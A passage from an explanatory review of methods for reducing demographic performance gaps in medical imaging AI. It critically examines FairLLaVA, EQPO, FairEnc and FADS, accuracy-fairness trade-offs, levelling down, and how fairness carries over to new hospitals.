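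The resampled model is therefore a better baseline for FairLLaVA than LLaVA-Rad is. FairLLaVA had smaller gaps than the resampled model on five of six measures. Its overall GREEN score was about the same, and its RadGraph F1 was three points higher. These results are good evidence for the method, but not for its effect on every individual gap. The youngest age group has 87 test reports and the smallest named racial group has 51, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

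FairLLaVA's team compared hidden states from the first, middle and last layers and chose the middle layer because its gaps were mostly the smallest. The gaps in that comparison are almost identical to those in the main results, so the team apparently used the test reports to choose the layer. This seems to favour FairLLaVA, and its gaps would probably be somewhat larger on new patients.

Bhosale and colleagues attribute the adversarial classifier's collapse to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses knowledge it had before. They argue that a classifier trained in advance and then frozen removes clinical information along with the demographic signal. Their follow-up experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they trained FairLLaVA against a frozen classifier to hide age, its GREEN score was 33.1, compared with 34.1 for the usual version. A loss of one point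 can't account for the baseline's fall to 9.4, so the baseline may have been badly tuned.

FairLLaVA made little difference on PadChest. Its overall GREEN score was 40.0, compared with 39.8 for LLaVA-Rad. The age gap fell from 31.5 to 30.5 points and the sex gap from 4.8 to 4.6. The remaining age gap was about three quarters the size of the overall score, though the team describes the reduction in gaps as substantial.

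The main results for the skin images in HAM10000 are equity-scaled scores, which rise with accuracy and fall as the gap between groups widens. For age, FairLLaVA scored 2.63 and the LLaVA baseline 2.02. If both models were right 75% of the time, the age gap would be about 28 points for FairLLaVA and 36 for the baseline. But the scores alone can't show whether FairLLaVA narrowed the gap or became more accurate.

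The team also checked whether hiding demographic information had erased real differences in disease. They ran the CheXpert labelling software on the radiologists' reports and on FairLLaVA's, and found that disease rates that were high in the first were mostly high in the second. But the rates are implausible. In the radiologists' reports, 78% of Hispanic patients supposedly had a pneumothorax, and 78% of White patients a pleural effusion, compared with 27% in Glocker and colleagues' data from the same hospital. The software probably counted every mention, including "no pneumothorax". If so, the check shows that FairLLaVA mentions the same topics as radiologists, not that it finds the same diseases.

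### Correcting for one attribute can worsen another

Bhosale and colleagues also trained versions of FairLLaVA that each hid only one attribute. The table gives the gaps in RadGraph F1 between patients who shared the other two attributes, such as men and women of the same race and age band.

| Attribute hidden in training | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-Rad) | 3.59 | 10.38 | 1.17 |
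| Race | 2.98 | 9.06 | 1.41 |
| Age | 4.12 | 8.17 | 1.61 |
| Sex | 2.89 | 9.29 | 1.18 |
| All three | 3.26 | 7.33 | 1.08 |

Hiding age narrowed the age gap by 2.2 points but widened the race and sex gaps by about half a point each. Hiding race widened the sex gap. The model may be replacing one shortcut with another. If it can no longer use age directly, it may rely more on features that differ between racial groups or between the sexes.

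The pattern isn't consistent. The version that hid sex had the smallest racial gap, but its sex gap was no smaller than LLaVA-Rad's. Hiding all three attributes at once gave the best result for age and sex. Most of these differences are under one point, and the groups are very small. After correcting for one attribute, a developer should at least measure the gaps for every recorded attribute.

FairLLaVA needs demographic labels for training, and many hospitals lack them. The team suggests that existing software could estimate the missing labels from the X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, such software identified sex with an AUROC of 0.95 and race with 0.89, but it put only 73% of patients in the right age band. Training on these estimates would therefore be least reliable for age, which had the largest gaps.

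### How EQPO changes the training signal

FairLLaVA is designed to remove demographic information, whereas EQPO uses it to give some patients more weight. *FairGRPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced EQPO under that earlier name and applied it to MedGemma 4B, among other models.

EQPO modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. The "group" in that name is a set of answers to the same question, not a group of patients. The model writes several answers about one image, ten in this study, and each earns a reward r of 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

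A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward of the ten answers and σ their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of the ten answers are right, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4, so each right answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.5. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that image.

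Every image counts equally in GRPO, so a large patient group dominates training. EQPO divides the advantage by a number that grows with the size of the group and with the model's success on it:

T_g = √N_g × r̄_g

Here N_g is the number of images from patient group g and r̄_g is the average reward on them. The software also calculates T for the whole dataset that the image comes from and divides by both numbers. It then rescales the batch to keep the total training signal about the same size.

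Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and the model performs equally well on both.

| | Majority | Minority | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Weight per image in GRPO | 1 | 1 | |
| Total signal in GRPO | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Weight per image in EQPO | 1/100 | 1/10 | |
| Total signal in EQPO | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |

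The minority group's share of the signal rises about ninefold. If the model is right 80% of the time for the majority but only 40% for the minority, the weight of each minority image doubles relative to the rest, and the group's share reaches 17%. The weight of minority images falls again as the model improves on them.

Dividing by N_g instead of its square root would give the two groups equal shares. Dai and colleagues tried this on QoQ-Med3, another medical model. The gap in sensitivity was 4.7 points instead of 5.5, but the average F1 fell from 0.302 to 0.272. They prefer the square root partly because the larger weights made training unstable.

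They also present a proof that EQPO makes accuracy more equal than GRPO does. It assumes that the groups start with about the same accuracy and that each group improves in proportion to its share of the training signal. The first assumption excludes the gap that EQPO is meant to close. The second does not account for similarities between patients, since a model that gets better at recognising melanoma in men will probably also get better at recognising it in women. The 9% figure therefore describes how the training signal is divided between groups, and only an experiment can show whether the gaps narrow.

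The weights for small groups may also depend largely on chance. The software appears to count patients and average their rewards separately in each batch of 512 images, and a batch may include only one or two patients from a small group. COVID-BLUES, the smallest of the study's seven datasets, supplied 266 of nearly 267,000 training examples. If the software draws examples in proportion to these numbers, it draws about one COVID-BLUES example for every two batches.

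### Grouping patients without labels

When a dataset doesn't record patients' age or sex, EQPO groups the images by how well the model answers questions about them. For each image, it lists the rewards for the model's answers, such as 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 for five answers. It then uses the k-means clustering algorithm to group images with similar lists, and treats each cluster as a patient group. EQPO gives more weight to small clusters and to those with many wrong answers.

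The order of the answers has no meaning, but it affects the clusters. For example, three images might have the rewards (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The model was right once on each of the first two images and never on the third. But the algorithm places the first image closer to the third than to the second, because its rewards differ from the third's in one position and from the second's in two. The clusters should still roughly separate easy images from hard ones.

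It is less clear whether the clusters also separate young patients from old ones. Dai and colleagues compared the clusters with the true demographic groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, and found an average of 0.109. The match was better in some datasets, such as a collection of mammograms from Vietnam in which patients over 75 made up 33% of one cluster and 3% of the other. The team acknowledges that clusters might instead reflect the type of scanner or the hospital.

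### MedGemma's results after EQPO

Dai and colleagues trained MedGemma 4B on seven public datasets at once, including chest X-rays, mammograms, skin images, CT scans and ultrasound. They compared patients by sex and by four age bands, but not by race or skin type. The table shows the main results, with gaps in precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate given in percentage points.

| Training method | Precision gap | Sensitivity gap | False-positive gap | F1 gap | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
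|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.42 | 6.48 | 4.82 | 0.080 | 80.02 | 0.312 |
| GRPO with resampling | 23.76 | 6.66 | 3.48 | 0.084 | 80.76 | 0.284 |
| GRPO with Group DRO | 16.04 | 7.37 | 4.99 | 0.087 | 81.19 | 0.327 |
| EQPO with labels | 11.67 | 6.66 | 5.33 | 0.072 | 81.83 | 0.322 |
| EQPO without labels | 25.15 | 11.56 | 5.69 | 0.107 | 79.23 | 0.351 |

With demographic labels, EQPO had a precision gap 27% smaller than that of Group DRO, the best of the rival methods on this measure. It also had the highest accuracy and the smallest F1 gap. But its gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate were slightly larger than plain GRPO's. The sensitivity gap matters most for patients whose disease the model might miss.

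No single model achieved both the 27% reduction in the precision gap and the 12.5% increase in F1 that the team combines in its conclusion. The F1 gain over GRPO comes from the version without labels, which had the smallest accuracy gap of any method but the widest gaps in precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate. The version with labels raised F1 by only 3%, and Group DRO did slightly better.

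The results table compares EQPO with other ways of training MedGemma further, but it has no row for the model as Google released it. The table therefore doesn't show whether any of these methods narrowed the original model's gaps between patient groups. A hospital deciding whether to replace MedGemma 4B with EquiMedGemma, the version trained with EQPO and labels, would need to know this.

The results on other models raise doubts about the precision gap in particular.

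| Starting model | Precision gap, GRPO → EQPO | Sensitivity gap, GRPO → EQPO | F1 gap, GRPO → EQPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11.4 → 16.8 | 9.1 → 5.6 | 0.097 → 0.045 |
| QoQ-Med3 8B | 16.6 → 22.7 | 10.4 → 5.5 | 0.092 → 0.053 |
| MedGemma 4B | 22.4 → 11.7 | 6.5 → 6.7 | 0.080 → 0.072 |

EQPO widened the precision gap and narrowed the sensitivity gap on two of the three models. On the third, MedGemma, it narrowed the precision gap and widened the sensitivity gap. Only the F1 gap narrowed on all three, and it narrowed least on MedGemma. A reliable effect on precision should not reverse direction from one model to the next, so chance may explain much of the change on MedGemma.

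The test data make this plausible. Every dataset counts equally in the averages, although the CheXpert test set has only 225 images and COVID-BLUES has 96 recordings from a collection of 63 patients. With 14 labels and four age bands, precision for a rare finding on CheXpert can depend on one or two patients. The results table gives no confidence intervals. MedGemma had also trained on all but 251 of the images in PAD-UFES-20, so it had already seen at least 208 of the 459 test images from that collection. This affects every row of the MedGemma table and makes the scores a poor guide to performance on new patients.

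Dai and colleagues also broke down F1 by patient group. Compared with GRPO, EQPO improved MedGemma's score for 25 of 33 groups, including every group in CheXpert. On HAM10000, F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.309 for patients aged 51 to 75. It fell from 0.383 to 0.302 for those aged 18 to 25 and from 0.262 to 0.186 for those aged 26 to 50, although Dai and colleagues describe any losses among younger patients as minimal. On the mammograms, F1 fell from 0.238 to 0.205 for patients over 75, one of the groups the method was meant to help.

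### Penalising the accuracy gap directly

A developer can also add the gap itself to the loss. Gu and colleagues, whose glaucoma study appeared earlier for its reweighting method, tried this on the same general model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

L = L_diagnosis + λ × (accuracy of the best group − accuracy of the worst group)

Accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so a small change in the model's weights usually leaves it unchanged and provides no gradient for training. The team replaced it with the average probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. Training can then reduce the penalty by raising this probability for the worst-performing group, or by lowering it for the best-performing group without helping anyone.

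The accuracy gap between ethnic groups did not change steadily with the strength of the penalty, λ. It was 3.80 points without a penalty, 2.10 with λ = 0.1, 6.04 with λ = 0.5 and 2.01 with λ = 1. Gu and colleagues suggest that λ = 0.5 favoured Hispanic patients too strongly. A simpler explanation is that the groups were small, with 76 Hispanic patients and 108 of unknown ethnicity. The whole increase from no penalty to λ = 0.5 came from the model classifying one more Hispanic patient correctly and one fewer patient of unknown ethnicity.

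The small batches may also have weakened the penalty. The team processed two images at a time and combined four batches before each update. If the software calculated the gap within each pair, the penalty would mostly have compared individual patients instead of groups, and fewer than one pair in 200 would have included both a Hispanic patient and one of unknown ethnicity.

### FairEnc and rewritten clinical notes

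Matching models can also learn demographic information from text. Many notes in Harvard-FairVLMed, the glaucoma collection, begin with a phrase such as "81-year-old white, non-Hispanic male", so training links the image to these words as well as to the disease.

*FairEnc* uses a language model to remove the demographic details from each note and then write five versions with random demographic details. The same patient might be a Black woman of 65 in one version and a Spanish speaker of 58 in another. Training pulls the text vectors of these versions together, so that the text encoder learns to ignore the differences between them. The method also penalises demographic information in the image vectors and trains the image encoder against classifiers that predict race, sex, ethnicity and language.

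In zero-shot tests, FairEnc reached an AUROC of 74.0%, compared with 68.4% for CLIP, and did better than CLIP in every patient group. The gap between racial groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 9.7 to 3.2 percentage points, but the gap between ethnic groups rose from 5.3 to 7.3 points.

These gains depend on finely tuned loss weights. Averaged over the four attributes, the difference between groups in the share of patients flagged was 7.1 points for CLIP and 5.1 for FairEnc. The paper reports 12 other settings of the weights, and in 11 of them the average difference was larger than CLIP's. Halving the weight of one penalty, for example, raised it to 10.7 points. A hospital using the method on its own images would need enough labelled patients from each group to repeat the tuning.

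FairEnc also did less well on colour retinal photographs from Egypt. It had the smallest differences between groups, but its AUROC was lower than CLIP's overall (71.7% compared with 75.1%), for both sexes and for all three age bands.

### Choosing balanced examples for the prompt

Generative models can learn from solved examples in the prompt without changing their weights. A user might show a model eight retinal images with the correct diagnoses and then ask about a ninth. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the choice of examples affects the gaps between patient groups.

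The FADS method first sorts the labelled images into 64 clusters and keeps those in which sex and diagnosis are most evenly mixed. For each new patient, it then picks the most similar examples from each of four categories: men with glaucoma, men without it, women with it and women without it. With eight examples, the prompt contains two from each category. The user can balance race or ethnicity instead of sex.

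| How the eight examples were chosen | Accuracy (%) | Sex gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64.9 | 5.14 | 11.33 | 13.18 | 9.88 |
| At random | 65.0 | 4.14 | 5.56 | 8.53 | 6.08 |
| Most similar to the patient | 65.3 | 3.21 | 4.15 | 15.03 | 7.46 |
| From different clusters | 64.7 | 1.81 | 3.63 | 12.70 | 6.05 |
| FADS | 66.4 | 3.73 | 7.09 | 6.42 | 5.75 |

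FADS halved the ethnicity gap compared with using no examples, but choosing examples at random produced most of that improvement. The average gap was only 0.33 points smaller with FADS than with random examples, and the racial gap was larger than with any other selection method. The test set has 1,000 patients, about 43 of them Hispanic, so one more correct answer for a Hispanic patient raises that group's accuracy by 2.3 points.

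A second table in the paper gives different figures for FADS with eight examples: an accuracy of 65.3%, a sex gap of 3.21 points and a racial gap of 4.15 points. The main table gives the same figures for choosing the most similar examples. The second table's sex and racial gaps for similar examples also match the main table's gaps for random ones. Li and colleagues may have mislabelled the rows in one of the tables, which makes it hard to know how well FADS did.

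Li and colleagues' explanation for the gaps is also uncertain. They report a correlation of 0.67 between the imbalance of the chosen examples and the size of the gap, and conclude that unbalanced examples cause unfairness. But ethnicity has both the most unbalanced examples and the smallest patient groups, and small groups tend to show larger gaps by chance. An extended version of FADS that balanced sex and race perfectly still chose examples that were more unbalanced by ethnicity than randomly chosen ones. Li and colleagues could test their explanation more directly by keeping the number of examples fixed, varying only the share from each ethnic group, and repeating the experiment with several random selections.

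## Whether higher accuracy comes at the cost of equity

The training methods in the previous section had mixed effects on accuracy. FairLLaVA scored slightly lower overall than LLaVA-Rad, while Dai and colleagues found that EQPO with demographic labels made MedGemma slightly more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Researchers often discuss such results as a "trade-off" between accuracy and fairness, a term that can refer to three claims that need different evidence.

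| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| More accurate models have wider gaps | Many models, trained without regard to fairness and tested on the same patients |
| Narrowing a gap lowers overall accuracy | One model trained with and without a fairness method, with everything else unchanged |
| Narrowing a gap harms the better-served group | Each group's own score before and after |

A method can raise overall accuracy and still harm the better-served group. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 900 patients in group A and 70% of 100 patients in group B, which makes it right for 88% overall. After retraining, it is right for 89% of group A and 85% of group B. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 4 and overall accuracy rises to 88.6%, but nine more patients in group A get a wrong result.

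### Do more accurate models have wider gaps?

*How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) compared six image encoders, none of them a vision-language model. Three were pretrained on everyday photographs and three on chest X-rays. The team fine-tuned all six on the same 76,205 CheXpert images and measured the average AUROC over 14 labels. The encoders pretrained on X-rays were more accurate but had wider gaps by sex and race. In some cases, their racial gap was wider than that of a model with no pretraining.

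The table gives results for combinations of these encoders and for one encoder type that the team pretrained on increasing amounts of X-ray data. Gaps are in AUROC points.

| Model | AUROC (%) | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three photograph encoders combined | 80.4 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Three X-ray encoders combined | 81.6 | 1.39 | 3.12 |
| All six combined | 81.4 | 1.12 | 2.84 |
| Pretrained on NIH X-rays | 80.0 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
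| Pretrained on CheXpert | 81.0 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| Pretrained on both | 81.4 | 1.29 | 2.82 |

The first two rows fit the claim that accuracy and fairness conflict, but the racial gaps differ by less than 0.2 points and the table gives no confidence intervals. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests on CheXpert, chance alone would have produced a racial AUROC gap of about 3.3 points. The sex gaps differ by more, and that difference is somewhat more convincing.

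In the last three rows, more pretraining data raised accuracy and narrowed both gaps, which contradicts the claim. Increasing pretraining from 200 to 800 passes through the data also raised AUROC from 79.2% to 79.9% and reduced the racial gap from 3.56 to 3.03 points. An encoder's pretraining data may therefore matter more for fairness than its accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that the X-ray encoders favoured White and Asian patients, the larger groups in CheXpert, while the photograph encoders favoured Black patients. Fine-tuning on equal numbers from each racial group helped, but the photograph encoders remained fairer in most cases.

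Later studies have not found a consistent pattern. Jin and colleagues ranked 11 models on nine image collections in 2024 and found no significant differences in overall AUROC or in the main fairness measures, though nine collections may be too few to reveal a modest difference. Another of their comparisons fits the claim. Fine-tuning the models with LoRA, instead of training only a classifier on fixed image vectors, raised average AUROC from 76.1% to 82.5% but widened the sex gap from 0.5 to 2.0 points. AUROC still rose for both sexes, by 7.7 points for women and 5.3 for men.

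Those sex gaps are probably underestimates. Each is the difference between women's and men's averages across three collections, so a gap favouring women in one collection can cancel a gap favouring men in another. Jin and colleagues report that the gap changes direction between MIMIC-CXR and the Harvard glaucoma images.

Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning widened the gaps between patient groups in most of the matching models they tested, although their test set was small. The exception was GLoRIA, whose small gaps may only reflect its weak overall performance.

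In a better-controlled test in 2026, Gupta and colleagues kept the Rad-DINO encoder fixed and trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on MIMIC-CXR. AUROC rose at each step for all eight labels, for example from 0.79 to 0.81 to 0.86 for pneumonia. The most accurate classifier had wider racial gaps than the simplest one for pneumonia but narrower ones for lung lesions. Only the gaps between X-ray views narrowed fairly consistently.

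Accuracy and fairness can also improve together. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that pretraining on artificially generated X-rays raised AUROC by an average of 6.5% and reduced the underdiagnosis gap by 19.3%. AUROC improved in every demographic group on every dataset.

Together, these studies don't support a general rule that more accurate models are less fair. High accuracy doesn't guarantee small gaps between patient groups either, since Yang and colleagues found larger gaps in CheXzero than in radiologists whose accuracy it matched.

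### The Pareto frontier

A developer who wants high accuracy and a small gap between patient groups can plot every available model on these two measures. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose four models have the same false-positive rate and are each tested on 1,000 sick patients, 800 from group A and 200 from group B.

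| Model | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Sick patients found | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92% | 80% | 896 | 12 |
| Q | 90% | 86% | 892 | 4 |
| R | 84% | 84% | 840 | 0 |
| S | 88% | 80% | 864 | 8 |

Model S is not on the frontier, because Q finds more patients and has a smaller gap. A developer who has S can therefore improve both measures by switching to Q. Among P, Q and R, a smaller gap always means fewer patients found, but the size of the trade-off varies. Q's gap is 8 points smaller than P's, and it misses 4 more patients. R's gap is only 4 points smaller than Q's, and it misses another 52.

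R is on this frontier even though both groups are better off with Q. This isn't visible in the plot, which shows only the overall result and the gap. A frontier based on each group's sensitivity would include P and Q but exclude R.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, plotted such frontiers for image classifiers. The team trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, 216 for each combination of four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and a method that removes demographic information closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. The team found the same general pattern in skin and retinal images. With so many models to choose from, some of the best results may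 be partly due to luck.

Error rates can change while AUROC stays the same, so a stable AUROC does not show that closing the gap did not worsen performance in other ways. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps tended to have lower F1 scores and average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds.

Models with more equal error rates between age groups also tended to have less equal calibration (a correlation of −0.85). A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the disease. If calibration differs between age groups, a doctor cannot interpret a 30% risk in the same way for a young patient and an old one.

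### When a gap closes from the top

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found that three of their methods could make every group worse off. These methods add a penalty for unequal scores to the training loss, with a weight λ. At high values of λ, the differences in sensitivity and specificity between groups disappeared, but AUROC fell sharply in all groups. No value of λ improved any group's overall performance, because any gain in sensitivity came with lower specificity.

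This seems to conflict with the *Nature Medicine* results, although Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on both studies. One likely reason is that the earlier study tried to equalise errors among both sick and healthy patients, while the later one measured only the error most likely to delay treatment, and equalising one error rate is easier. The later paper also acknowledges that enforcing equal error rates often causes levelling down.

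Jin and colleagues' results show why evaluations should report a score for each patient group. The table gives AUROC in percent after LoRA fine-tuning, averaged over three collections.

| Method | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 83.25 | 81.30 | 1.95 |
| Group DRO | 79.95 | 78.73 | 1.22 |
| Removing demographic information | 80.08 | 80.70 | 0.62 |
| Resampling | 84.32 | 82.46 | 1.86 |

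Removing demographic information gave the smallest gap between the sexes, but AUROC fell by 3.2 points for women and 0.6 for men. Resampling was the only method that improved performance for both sexes, though it barely changed the gap. Comparing the methods by the gap alone would therefore lead to the wrong choice. On a separate task, outlining skin lesions, one fairness method reduced accuracy for both sexes and widened the gap.

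Levelling down can be avoided in some cases. *FairGen* (2026) adds synthetic images to the training data. In one comparison, this raised AUROC for men, who had the lower score, from 0.71 to 0.74, which accounted for most of the narrowing of the gap between men and women. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaces the last layer of a chest X-ray classifier with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. It reports smaller gaps with the same or better overall performance on four conditions.

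Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why levelling down is common. A rule that two groups must have equal sensitivity doesn't specify the level. If a model finds 90% of sick patients in group A and 70% in group B, it could satisfy the rule at 90%, at 80% or at zero. Raising group B to 90% lowers accuracy because it means flagging many patients with low scores, most of them healthy. Bringing both groups to 80%, by flagging some borderline patients in group B and no longer flagging some in group A, lowers accuracy less. Software that maximises accuracy under an equality rule will therefore tend to reduce group A's sensitivity as well as raise group B's.

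### Is equality worth a worse result?

The clinical objection to equalising groups by lowering accuracy in one of them is that it harms patients for no medical benefit. Suppose the developer of a cancer screening model has raised its sensitivity in group B from 70% to 80% and can't raise it further without too many false alarms. Lowering sensitivity in group A from 90% to 80% would then make the groups equal, but for every 1,000 people with cancer in group A, 100 more would go undiagnosed, and no additional cancers would be found in group B.

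Philosophers raise a more general version of this complaint, called the levelling-down objection. It often relies on the view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the example of a lifeboat that will sink with three passengers but not with two. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for one to be sacrificed.

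Other theories of justice do not lead to this conclusion. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and sufficientarians want everyone to reach an adequate level. Both could favour spending more effort on group B, but neither has a reason to make the model worse for group A.

Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, at least when people have done nothing to deserve it. This view has some force in medicine, because patients don't choose their age, sex or race, and it is hard to say why one group should bear more of a model's errors. An egalitarian can also value things other than equality. On this pluralist view, levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall.

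Levelling down may also have good indirect effects. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts ruled on same-sex marriage, which put pressure on the state to extend the right. A hospital might similarly refuse to use a model for any patient until it works well for all of them. Some patients would lose a useful tool in the meantime, but the developer would have a strong reason to improve it. This argument supports delaying a model's use more than deliberately weakening the model.

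Equal treatment can also insult one of the groups. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black and white residents then had the same access, but the closure still expressed contempt for Black residents.

Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justified in medical uses of AI. They point out that accurate screening is not a scarce good, since finding a cancer in one patient takes nothing from another. This is less true if a hospital can offer only a limited number of follow-up scans. Flagging fewer patients in group A could then free scans for group B, but that would be redistribution rather than levelling down, because someone in group B would benefit.

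They propose setting a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. With a minimum sensitivity of 85%, only model Q in the earlier table would qualify. Zhang and colleagues discuss a related rule, minimax fairness, which chooses the model that does best for its worst-off group. Group DRO tries to do something similar during training.

This rule also picks Q, whose worse-off group has a sensitivity of 86%, compared with 84% for R and 80% for P and S. Choosing by the smallest gap would pick R instead. Improving the result for the worst-off group can be difficult, though. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no method significantly outperformed simply balancing the groups in the training data. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends reporting average performance and each group's performance alongside any gap, which would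 at least reveal levelling down.

### Fairness at a new hospital

A model's position on the frontier may change when another hospital uses it. The *Nature Medicine* team tested its MIMIC-CXR classifiers on images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models with the highest overall AUROC on the Boston images also tended to have the highest elsewhere.

Models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer on outside data. The team compared 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient attribute. The correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for pleural effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in five combinations and positive but weak in three more. Models on the Pareto frontier in Boston were often no longer on it when tested on outside data.

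A gap changes when the move affects one group more than another:

new gap between women and men = old gap + (change for women − change for men)

A classifier trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled sick women and sick men "no finding" at rates that differed by only 0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Removing the original gap would have barely reduced the new one.

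The team also looked for a better way to choose a model when only data from the original hospital is available, testing eight rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient attribute. Choosing the model whose image vectors contained the least information about patients' demographics led, on average, to smaller gaps between patient groups in the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data.

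The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks. The paper gives a P value of about 10⁻⁹³, which is impossibly small for two sets of 42 results. The error probably has the same cause as the one in the CheXzero study. Gupta and colleagues' results on race encoding in Rad-DINO, described earlier, count against the rule, although they come from a single hospital.

These results come from image classifiers, and generative models may behave differently because their errors also depend on the prompt. Still, the results suggest that a hospital can use benchmark AUROC to shortlist models but should not rely on a published fairness gap to choose between them. It needs to measure sensitivity and false alarms for each group on its own recent patients, at the threshold it intends to use. The *Nature Medicine* paper recommends continuing to monitor each group after deployment, and notes that the US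 Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate clinical AI models on outside data. If a hospital has too few patients from a group for a reliable estimate, it could pool its results with those of similar hospitals, as long as it also compares the groups within each hospital.
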